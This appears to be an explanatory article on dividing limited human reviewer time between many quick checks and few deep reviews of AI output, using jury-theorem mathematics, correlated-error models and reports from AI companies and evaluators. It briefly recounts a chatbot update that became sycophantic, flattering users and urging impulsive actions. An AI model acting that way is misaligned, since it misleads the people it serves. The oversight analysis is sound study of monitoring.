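# When many shallow human checks beat few deep reviews for overseeing AI

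## What are shallow checks and deep reviews, and how is AI checked today?

Organisations that build or use AI systems have people check some of the output, such as code, answers to customers and summaries of documents. Few have enough reviewers to look closely at all of it, so they have to decide how to divide the reviewers' time. For example, a company with 100 reviewer-hours for one week of an AI system's output could do 2,000 shallow checks of three minutes each or 50 deep reviews of two hours each. The shallow checks would cover forty times as many outputs, with one-fortieth of the time on each. It is not obvious which option would find more of the system's faults.

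### The basic terms

A *shallow check* is a judgement that a person makes in seconds or minutes, from what is on the screen, usually without special expertise. A *deep review* takes hours or more, and the reviewer can gather new evidence, run tests and use expertise. The same person can reach opposite verdicts using the two methods. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on how OpenAI checks its programmers' work, gives an example. An automated reviewer had commented on Trębacz's own code, and several times a comment looked plainly wrong, but Trębacz found after an hour of digging that it was right. A three-minute check would have reached the wrong answer, with nothing to reveal the mistake.

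Shallow checks are quick enough that a company can choose how to spread them. If the system produced 2,000 outputs in the week, each output could be checked by one person. *Coverage*, the share of items that anyone judges, would then be 100%. With the same number of checks, 400 of the outputs could each be checked by five people. This *redundancy*, where several reviewers judge the same item, would cut coverage to 20%. Fifty deep reviews, each done by one reviewer on a different output, would cover 2.5%.

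A reviewer's *competence*, written *p*, is the probability that the reviewer judges a given item correctly. It can vary widely between items. The same person might have a *p* of 0.95 on an answer that misspells the customer's name and a *p* of 0.3 on a fluent answer that cites a nonexistent court case. An average over many items hides this variation and can make a reviewer look more competent than they are. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time but catches none of the faulty outputs.

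So it helps to count two kinds of error separately: *false acceptances*, which let faulty items through, and *false alarms*, which are objections to sound ones. A reviewer, human or machine, can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Trębacz describes two ways of asking OpenAI's GPT-5 to review code. Asking for every possible problem catches more real ones but buries them among false alarms, while asking only for serious bugs produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. Trębacz's rule for automated reviewers, which fits human ones just as well, is that a comment is worth making when the damage it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of verifying it plus the harm it would do if it were wrong.

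When several people judge the same item, their verdicts have to be combined into one. Under the *majority rule*, the panel's verdict is whatever more than half its members say. Under the *any-flag rule*, a single objection stops the item. Suppose five people glance at an AI-written reply to a bank's customer, and only one notices that the interest rate is wrong. The reply goes out under the majority rule, which is a false acceptance, but is held back under the any-flag rule. If the rate was correct and the lone objector misread it, the majority rule still lets the reply out, while the any-flag rule holds back a good reply, which is a false alarm. Adding reviewers under the any-flag rule can therefore only reduce false acceptances and only increase false alarms. Under the majority rule, the effect of adding reviewers depends on how competent they are.

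### Ratings, and how they train a model

The most familiar shallow check is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. In a similar check, the paired comparison, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Companies use both to compare versions of a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and looking at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used the product.

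Ratings can also be used to change the model, which has larger consequences. Developers start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called a reward, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI describes many sources of reward, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

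Training involves far too many responses for people to score by hand, so developers usually build a second model, a *reward model*, to predict human raters' judgments. The reward model gives each response a numerical score, and developers use the paired comparisons to tune it until the difference between two scores predicts which response people chose. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers response A, with score *a*, to response B, with score *b*, is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, about 73% of raters should pick it, and if it leads by two, about 88% should. The reward model can then replace the raters and score as many new responses as the training needs.

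Training raises the predicted approval of someone who looked at the answer briefly, and nothing in that formula measures whether A is true. This works well when approval and quality go together, and it is a large part of why chatbots are pleasant to use. When they differ, training still favors the answer that people approve of. A wrong verdict in an ordinary check lets one bad output through, but a wrong verdict shared by many raters, once it is part of the reward, makes that kind of bad output more common for every user.

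OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The thumbs data may not have been the only cause, because the company had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

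### Approving what an agent does

A newer shallow check came with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and can act on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, long asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. The user read a line or two and clicked to answer.

Each click is a security decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a developer faces dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that users approve nearly every action. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default used an automated classifier that judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or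 twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Deep reviews in practice

An expert audit is at the opposite extreme from a click on "approve". In a large recent one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on the audit, interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The AI news site Bot Mutiny, in its summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the staffing as about two and a half full-time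 people. At forty hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours on one question, enough time for 22,000 three-minute checks.

Three-minute checks probably could not have answered that question, however many there were, because the evidence was inside the company. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that this had happened and describe roughly what was missing. Readers still have to trust a handful of reviewers for much of the reasoning, and nobody outside can easily repeat their work.

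The same access let METR write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Who the reviewers are matters more when there are so few of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also announces that a METR team has started to receive access like an employee's.

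Some expert examinations are smaller. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model before its release. METR ran a small number of its own tests, but its assessment rested mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. The assessment was still far more thorough than a quick check.

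*Red-teaming* is a deep review in which reviewers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. For the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI had expert staff and external testers look for gaps in its safeguards. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.

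Code review is harder to classify as shallow or deep. Programmers usually submit changes in bundles called pull requests, which a colleague is supposed to read before they are added to the shared code. A colleague who reads the change line by line, opens the surrounding files and runs the tests is doing a deep review, while one who scrolls to the bottom and types "looks good" is doing a shallow check. The project's records may well show the same approval for both. Even the formal rules can be unclear to outsiders. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described, based on a leaked internal email, a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

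Deep reviews can never cover much, but a few picked at random can still show that something is wrong with the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits of this kind, which no AI company has yet tried. Expert auditors would pick a piece of a company's research and question the people responsible, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes and without AI help, to find out whether they understand what they have built. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90% chance. These figures assume that failures are independent. One failure is enough to raise the alarm about an organisation, but the audits do not stop faulty items that nobody picked.

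### Why attention is short

Reviewers have limited time, and the amount of work waiting for them has risen sharply. The best figures come from software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but someone still has to read those lines. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes it as one already. The same article reports that by mid-2026 programmers were saving 275 million changes a week on GitHub, the main site where they share code, compared with nearly one billion in all of 2025.

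Bodkin and colleagues studied how code review changed between early 2024 and spring 2026, using public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Over that period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. The share of changes formally reviewed by at least one other person stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without visible AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Most changes were still reviewed, but the reviews seem to have become shallower. Cleaner or more repetitive code would also draw fewer comments per line, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

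*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Definitions differ in whether they stress volume or difficulty. Dario Amodei and co-authors wrote in 2016 about making good use of limited human oversight, while Samuel Bowman and co-authors wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues think volume may overwhelm reviewers long before difficulty does.

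The most common remedy so far is to have AI do some of the reviewing. Trębacz says that a review model reads every pull request in OpenAI's internal code. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer, and estimated from past records that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects and found that reviews involving AI agents often reached a decision faster. These reviews were no better by the study's measure of quality, which counts warning signs such as very large changes or heavy reliance on one reviewer. Most combinations of human and AI reviewers had more of these signs than human-only review did, but agents also tended to get the larger changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI review. Trębacz also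 warns that some developers at OpenAI have begun to treat the automated reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe, even though the reviewer is part of the same model that writes the code.

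## How much do extra checks help when mistakes are independent?

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest mathematical case for trusting many weak judges. His *jury theorem* applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and *p* is above one half. The votes are also independent, so learning that one member was wrong would not change the odds that the next one was. Under these conditions, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

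A panel that judges whether an AI system's answer is acceptable fits this description, except that its reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. They look at the same screen and can fall for the same trick. Shared mistakes usually make real panels do worse than independent ones would, so the independent case gives a rough upper limit on how much extra checks can help.

### Condorcet's theorem

Let P(n, p) be the probability that a majority of *n* reviewers is right, with *n* odd so that there are no ties. It is the total probability of all the outcomes in which more than half of them judge correctly:

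P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

In this formula *k* is the number of reviewers who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* they are. With three reviewers at *p* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. Together that makes 0.784. The same sum gives the accuracy of larger panels:

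| Reviewers | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

A majority vote of about 15 reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, or seven who are each right 80% of the time, matches a single reviewer who is right 95% of the time. Fifteen three-minute checks take 45 minutes, which would save 75 minutes if the only other way to reach 95% were a two-hour deep review. How much accuracy a longer review adds, though, depends on the task.

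The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the theorem by comparing each vote to a toss of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the share that are correct tends to get closer to *p*, the chance that any one vote is correct. If *p* is above one half, that share will almost certainly end up above one half as well. With 25 reviewers who are each right with probability 0.7, the expected number of correct votes is 17.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A wrong majority would require 12 or fewer correct votes, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the expected number.

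This explains the eventual near-certainty, but not why every extra pair of reviewers helps. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that part by asking when two newcomers can change the verdict. They can do so only if the existing panel has split by a single vote. If the wrong side leads by one, the newcomers correct the verdict when both of them are right. If the right side leads by one, they spoil it when both are wrong. Corrections outnumber spoiled verdicts by *p* to 1 − *p*, or seven to three at *p* = 0.7. For a panel of n = 2m + 1, the net gain is exactly

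C(n, m) · (p(1 − p))^(m + 1) · (2p − 1)

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, going from one reviewer to three raises the accuracy of the majority vote by 8.4 percentage points. Going from 23 to 25 raises it by only 0.4 points, because two more votes can change the result only when the panel is split by one vote, which is rare in a panel that large.

Adding reviewers improves a panel's accuracy slowly when each reviewer is barely better than a coin toss. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, note that when *p* is just above one half, the advantage of a large panel grows only with the square root of its size. A panel of 101 reviewers at 0.51 would be right about 58% of the time, and reaching 95% would take roughly 6,800 reviewers. As a rule of thumb, halving the amount by which *p* exceeds one half quadruples the panel size needed for the same accuracy.

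When p is 0.5, extra reviewers make no difference. Below that, the factor (2p − 1) is negative, and each extra pair of reviewers makes the panel less accurate. A reviewer might be right only 30% of the time about the fluent answer that cites a nonexistent court case. A panel of 25 such reviewers would be right less than 2% of the time, so a single reviewer would be the best panel for that item.

Worse, nobody can tell from the votes alone whether reviewers are usually right or usually wrong about such items. A count of 23 to 2 could arise either way. *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021, revised March 2026) shows formally that someone who starts with no view on which is the case should still give the majority a 50% chance of being right, however lopsided the vote. Confidence in a majority has to rest on other evidence,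 such as the reviewers' record on similar items with known answers.

### Panels of unequal reviewers

The theorem still holds when reviewers differ a fair amount in ability, as real ones do. Arrhenius and Markström explain that a large panel's accuracy approaches 100% if average competence stays at some fixed level above one half. For a given average, a mixed panel is at least as accurate as a uniform one. A majority vote of three reviewers with competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three reviewers at 0.7.

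Arrhenius and Markström warn against crediting this benefit to variety itself. A panel of three with competences of 1, 1 and 0.1 also averages 0.7 and is never wrong, but only because its two perfect members always outvote the third.

Adding quick checks to a deep review lowers the reviewers' average accuracy. Suppose two quick reviewers who are each right 70% of the time join a deep reviewer who is right 95% of the time, and each gets one vote. The majority is right only 89% of the time, because the two quick reviewers can outvote the deep reviewer. With ten quick reviewers, the panel is still slightly less accurate than the deep reviewer alone, and it takes twelve to do better. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts that earlier theorists found the same initial drop when much weaker voters join a group, and concluded that some committees have a best size beyond which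 new members do harm.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two independent reviewers to an equal-vote panel improves it if their weights add up to more than the weight of its strongest member. A reviewer's weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the reviewer is right, and it is how much their vote would count in the best voting system for independent reviewers. In the paper's example, two people who are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.65 join a group whose members are all right with probability 0.7. The newcomers' weights are 0.41 and 0.62, which total 1.02, while each existing member's weight is 0.85. The group therefore improves, whatever its size, even though its average competence falls.

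The deep reviewer at 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, and the two quick reviewers have a combined weight of only 1.69, so adding them fails the test. If the company weighted the votes this way, the deep reviewer would outvote three dissenting quick reviewers but not four.

Most companies probably don't know their reviewers' competence well enough to set such weights. A simpler option is to let people abstain. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models an election in which all voters want the same outcome, each knows how good their own information is, and every vote counts equally. The least informed voters do best to abstain, because an uninformed vote is most likely to change the result when it is wrong. Voters with moderate expertise should still vote, however many better-informed people there are, and in simple examples 50 to 60% of the electorate votes. This supports giving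 review panels a "not sure" button, provided that reviewers can tell when they are guessing.

### How many weak reviewers equal a strong one?

A fixed panel wastes effort on easy items. If the first eight of 15 reviewers agree, the other seven cannot change the verdict. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis analyse a rule that avoids much of this waste: collect votes one at a time, and stop as soon as one side leads by a set margin *d*. Each vote comes from a new, randomly chosen reviewer who has not seen the earlier ones. If the odds that a single vote is right are φ = p / (1 − p), then the probability Q that the verdict is right, and the average number of votes it takes, are

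Q = φ^d / (1 + φ^d)

average votes = d · (2Q − 1) / (2p − 1)

In the first formula, the verdict's odds of being right equal a single vote's odds raised to the power of the margin. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, a single vote has odds of 3 to 1, so the verdict has odds of 9 to 1 with a margin of two, 27 to 1 with a margin of three and 81 to 1 with a margin of four. The average number of votes grows much more slowly, at most with the square of the margin and usually closer to linearly.

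If each reviewer is right with probability 0.7, collecting votes until one answer leads by four gives an accuracy of 0.967 and takes 9.3 votes on average. A fixed panel needs 19 members to match that accuracy, though it uses only about 14 votes on average if voting stops once the remaining votes can't change the result.

The two formulas together give an exchange rate between weak and strong reviewers. For any target accuracy, the average number of votes needed is inversely proportional to

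(2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p))

so this is what one vote is worth. The first factor measures how steadily the count drifts towards the right answer, and the second is the voting weight from the previous section of the argument, which measures how far a single vote should shift anyone's opinion. Both shrink to zero as *p* approaches one half, so the value of a vote falls steeply:

| Competence | Relative value of one vote | Votes needed to match one at 0.95 |
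|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 132 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 2.65 | 1 |

At a competence of 0.7, early stopping roughly halves the 15 votes that a fixed panel needed. The numbers are approximate because margins have to be whole votes, but they show that a small improvement in a weak check can replace several extra checks. One reviewer at 0.7 does as much as four at 0.6, so if doubling the length of a check raised competence from 0.6 to 0.7, a company would do better with half as many checks of twice the length.

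### A bank's money-laundering alerts

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis apply their formulas to a real review operation. A bank's software flags transactions that might be money laundering, and investigators decide whether to escalate each alert or dismiss it. The data cover 1,000 alerts with known answers, 19.2% of which deserved escalation. Twenty-one investigators labelled every alert at each of two levels of experience, giving 42,000 labels. (Elsewhere in the paper there are 42 investigators, 21 at each level.)

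Juniors were right on 74.7% of alerts on average and seniors on 84.0%, and a senior's vote cost about 1.5 times as much. The groups overlapped: the best junior, at 85.0%, beat the average senior. Taking a junior's vote as one unit of cost, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis calculate what each option would achieve:

| Margin | Juniors' accuracy | Seniors' accuracy | Juniors' cost per alert | Seniors' cost per alert |
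|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.897 | 0.965 | 3.22 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 5.62 | 6.53 |
| 4 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 7.89 | 8.80 |
| 5 | 0.996 | – | 10.04 | – |

To reach the bank's target of 98% accuracy, juniors need a margin of four, which costs 7.89 units per alert. Seniors need a margin of three, which costs 6.53 units, or 17% less. Seniors are cheaper here because each of their votes is worth 2.1 junior votes but costs the bank only 1.5 times as much.

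Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis mistakenly add that if the bank could accept an accuracy of about 96%, juniors with a margin of three would be "the cheapest option of all", at 5.62 units. In their own table, seniors with a margin of two cost 4.10 units, 27% less, and are slightly more accurate, at 96.5%. Juniors are cheapest if the bank needs only about 90% accuracy. They reach that for 3.22 units, whereas a single senior's vote is only 84% accurate and the next senior option costs 4.10 units.

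These figures are predictions, and no panel of investigators has tested them. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis checked the formulas by simulation, drawing each vote separately and at random from the labels the investigators had given, so the simulated votes were independent by design. The cost calculation also assumes every alert has the same average difficulty. On an alert that misleads most juniors, requiring a wider margin would make the wrong verdict more likely.

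Overall accuracy can also mislead here, because someone who dismissed every alert unread would score 80.8%, more than the average junior. The formulas assume that investigators are equally accurate on suspicious and innocent alerts. Under that assumption, juniors with a margin of four would miss two or three of the 192 suspicious alerts, but they would miss 13 with the same overall accuracy if all their errors fell on suspicious alerts.

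### When one objection is enough

Majority rule treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. Shteingart and colleagues prove that it makes the fewest errors when reviewers are equally skilled and both answers are equally likely at the outset. AI oversight typically meets neither condition, since reviewers differ in skill and most outputs are sound. More generally, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that the best rule may require more or fewer than half of the votes.

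Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty and reviewers are right 70% of the time on faulty and sound outputs alike. Objections then have to outnumber approvals by at least five before an output is more likely to be faulty than sound. But if a missed fault does 49 times as much damage as a false alarm, the greater harm offsets the rarity of faults, and a simple majority is again the best rule. If a missed fault is more harmful still, a minority of objectors should be able to stop the output.

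The margin rule can handle this with a different margin for each decision. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis give an example that requires a lead of three to flag an account for money laundering but a lead of one to dismiss the alert. A company worried about missing faults could block an output once objections lead by one and approve it only once approvals lead by three. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, this would catch 95% of faulty outputs, compared with 84% for a margin of two on both sides. But it would also block 41% of sound outputs instead of 16%.

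Under the any-flag rule, a single objection stops the output. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 0.2 probability of noticing a subtle flaw, they all miss it with probability 0.8^10 = 0.11, so the chance that at least one objects is 0.89. Under majority rule, the same ten people would stop the output less than 1% of the time. Each is far more likely to miss the flaw than to notice it, so, by Condorcet's theorem, the majority is even more likely to be wrong than any one reviewer. The any-flag rule can benefit from reviewers who usually miss a flaw, as long as they object to faulty outputs more often than to sound ones.

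False alarms build up in the same way. If each reviewer objects to 5% of sound outputs, the chance that at least one of ten objects to a given sound output is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Out of 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty, the panel would catch about 18 of the faulty ones and hold back 393 sound ones. The company could require more objections:

| Objections needed | Faulty outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs held back (of 980) |
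|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 393 |
| 2 | 12 | 84 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 |

The right number depends partly on how long it takes to find out whether an objection is correct. Someone can check a quoted interest rate in a minute, so 393 false alarms of that kind might be tolerable. An objection that a program contains a security hole could take a day to settle, so nobody could investigate hundreds of those.

### Checking more outputs instead

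Checking one output ten times takes as long as checking ten outputs once each. The company with 2,000 three-minute checks a week could have ten people check each of 200 outputs. About four of those outputs would be faulty, and under the any-flag rule the reviewers would catch 3.6 of them on average. If the company instead checked 2,000 outputs once each, about 40 would be faulty, and the reviewers would catch eight on average, even though each reviewer has only a 0.2 chance of noticing a flaw. False alarms would also rise, from 79 to 98, but by much less in percentage terms than the number of faults caught.

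Checking each output once finds more faults than checking fewer outputs several times, because reviewers never find the same fault twice. Three people who notice the same flaw have still found only one fault. To find as many faults as possible with equally good reviewers, a second check of an output is worthwhile only when every output has been checked once. Repeated checks make more sense when one particular output has to be right, such as a command that would delete a customer's data.

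Checking more outputs helps most when faults are rare. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 outputs has a fault that anyone would spot at once, such as an answer in the wrong language. The probability that a random sample of N outputs contains at least one example is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 3% for 30 outputs and 95% for 3,000. Reviewers could spend 100 hours on either 30 reviews of three hours and twenty minutes each or 3,000 checks of two minutes each. The deep reviewers would learn a lot about 30 outputs but would probably never see the fault.

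If the company checks 3,000 random outputs for an obvious fault and finds none, it can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs. If it checks only 30 and finds none, it can be equally confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 1 in 10.

This advantage shrinks when faults are harder to notice. If a quick reviewer notices the fault with probability 0.2 when it is there, the chance that 3,000 checks will reveal it drops from 95% to 45%. That is still far better than the 3% for thirty deep reviews, even if the deep reviewers never miss anything. With a hundred times as many checks, the quick reviewers stay ahead until their chance of noticing the fault falls below 1 in 100. For some faults, that chance is zero. If a flaw in a program shows up only when someone runs the code, people who only read the screen will not find it, no matter how many checks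 they do.

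## What happens when reviewers make the same mistakes?

Reviewers who read the same screen with similar knowledge tend to miss the same mistakes. These *correlated errors* can make each extra reviewer less useful, so that a company needs more people to reach a given accuracy. They can also limit accuracy no matter how many reviewers the company adds.

### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose *n* reviewers judge many items, each is right with average probability *p*, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong about it too, while if ρ is 1, the two are always right or wrong together.

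Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has a covariance of ρ · p(1 − p). The share of reviewers who are right about an item is the average of *n* scores. To find its variance, add up the *n* variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then divide by n²:

variance of the share = p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With *m* independent reviewers, the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. The two are equal when

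m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This *m* is the *effective number of reviewers*, the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would vary as much as that of the *n* correlated reviewers. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this formula, which survey statisticians have long used. As *n* grows, *m* approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 10 reviewers count as 5.3, 100 count as 9.2 and 1,000 count as 9.9.

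Even modest correlation between reviewers' votes can make verdicts less accurate. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis simulated reviewers who are each right 75% of the time and vote until one side leads by three. The verdict was right 96% of the time when votes were independent, 94% when each reviewer had a 10% chance of repeating the previous vote, and 88% when that chance was 30%. Copied votes also build a lead quickly, so the voting stopped sooner than it should have.

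### Same correlation, different limits

The effective number measures how much the votes vary, not how often the majority is right. Suppose each of a company's reviewers is right with probability 0.8 on 90% of items and with probability 0.3 on the other 10%, which are deceptive. On any given item, the reviewers err independently.

One reviewer is right on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of items, and a majority of 11 is right on 89.7%. But on the deceptive items, accuracy falls from 30% with one reviewer to 8% with 11. These items are *majority-wrong*, meaning that a typical reviewer is more likely to be wrong about them than right, so a larger panel does worse. As the panel grows, it gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong, and its overall accuracy settles at 90%.

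A deep reviewer who is right 92% of the time therefore beats a crowd of any size. The crowd's accuracy peaks at about 90.2% with 19 reviewers, then falls back towards 90% as the crowd grows.

Now imagine a second company whose reviewers are right with probability 0.9 on half of its items and 0.6 on the other half. Their average is also 75%. The correlation is the same too. When reviewers err independently on any given item, the covariance between two of them equals the variance of *p* across items. That is 0.0225 at both companies, and dividing it by 0.75 × 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.12. Yet the second company has no majority-wrong items, so a large enough panel would get everything right:

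| Reviewers | Effective number | Accuracy if independent | Items at 0.9 and 0.6 | Items at 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 6.4 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 7.8 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 8.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

With up to 11 reviewers, the company with the deceptive items does better, so a small trial would not reveal its lower limit. Knowing the average accuracy and the correlation wouldn't help either, because both are the same for the two companies. The company would have to collect many judgements on items with known answers and measure the accuracy for each item separately.

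Aksu proves the general rule for reviewers who err independently apart from the effect of some shared circumstance. As the panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that the circumstance pushes the reviewers' accuracy below one half. If shared causes make items harder but leave reviewers better than a coin toss, the panel only needs more reviewers to reach the same accuracy.

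The average also doesn't show which items the remaining errors fall on. In 1,000 items from the company where a tenth are deceptive, one reviewer makes about 250 mistakes, 70 of them on deceptive items. A panel of 11 makes only about 103, but 92 of those are on deceptive items. The extra reviewers remove most of the mistakes on ordinary items but add 22 on deceptive ones. If the deceptive items are also the dangerous ones, the company may be worse off with the panel, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

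### Evidence that misleads everyone

Most reviewers can be wrong about an item because they all judge it from the same misleading evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of a gust of wind that carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror learns about the hair, and adding more jurors would not make it less incriminating.

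Jurors all see the same evidence in court, and the law forbids them to use any other. Condorcet's theorem might apply if each juror had examined the scene from a different angle and found separate evidence. People who judge an AI system's answer from what is on the screen are in a similar position to real jurors.

Dietrich and List show why shared evidence breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose an onlooker knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The onlooker would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong as well. If the votes were independent, the first ten mistakes would be no reason to expect an eleventh.

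In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They imagine an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could without knowing the truth. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. Each juror agrees with the ideal observer with some probability *c* above one half, and jurors depart from the ideal reading independently of one another.

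Let *q* be the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A majority can be right in two ways: the evidence points to the truth and most jurors read it correctly, or the evidence is misleading and most jurors misread it. If *c* is the same for all evidence and *q* is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, the accuracy of a majority of *n* is

q · P(n, c) + (1 − q) · (1 − P(n, c))

where P(n, c) is Condorcet's formula with *c* in place of *p*. As *n* grows, P(n, c) approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches *q*. If the evidence is sound 95% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time, one juror is right 77% of the time, 11 are right 94% of the time, and no panel can exceed 95%. Dietrich and List prove that the limit also holds when some evidence is harder to read than other evidence, as long as *c* stays above one half. Extra jurors bring the verdict closer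 to the best possible reading of the evidence, but they cannot improve the evidence itself.

Earlier theorists had studied jurors who follow an opinion leader or belong to a school of thought. According to Dietrich and List, in most of those models a jury's accuracy still approaches certainty as more jurors are added, only more slowly, provided that the votes aren't too highly correlated. When jurors share evidence, accuracy also rises more slowly, but it levels off below certainty.

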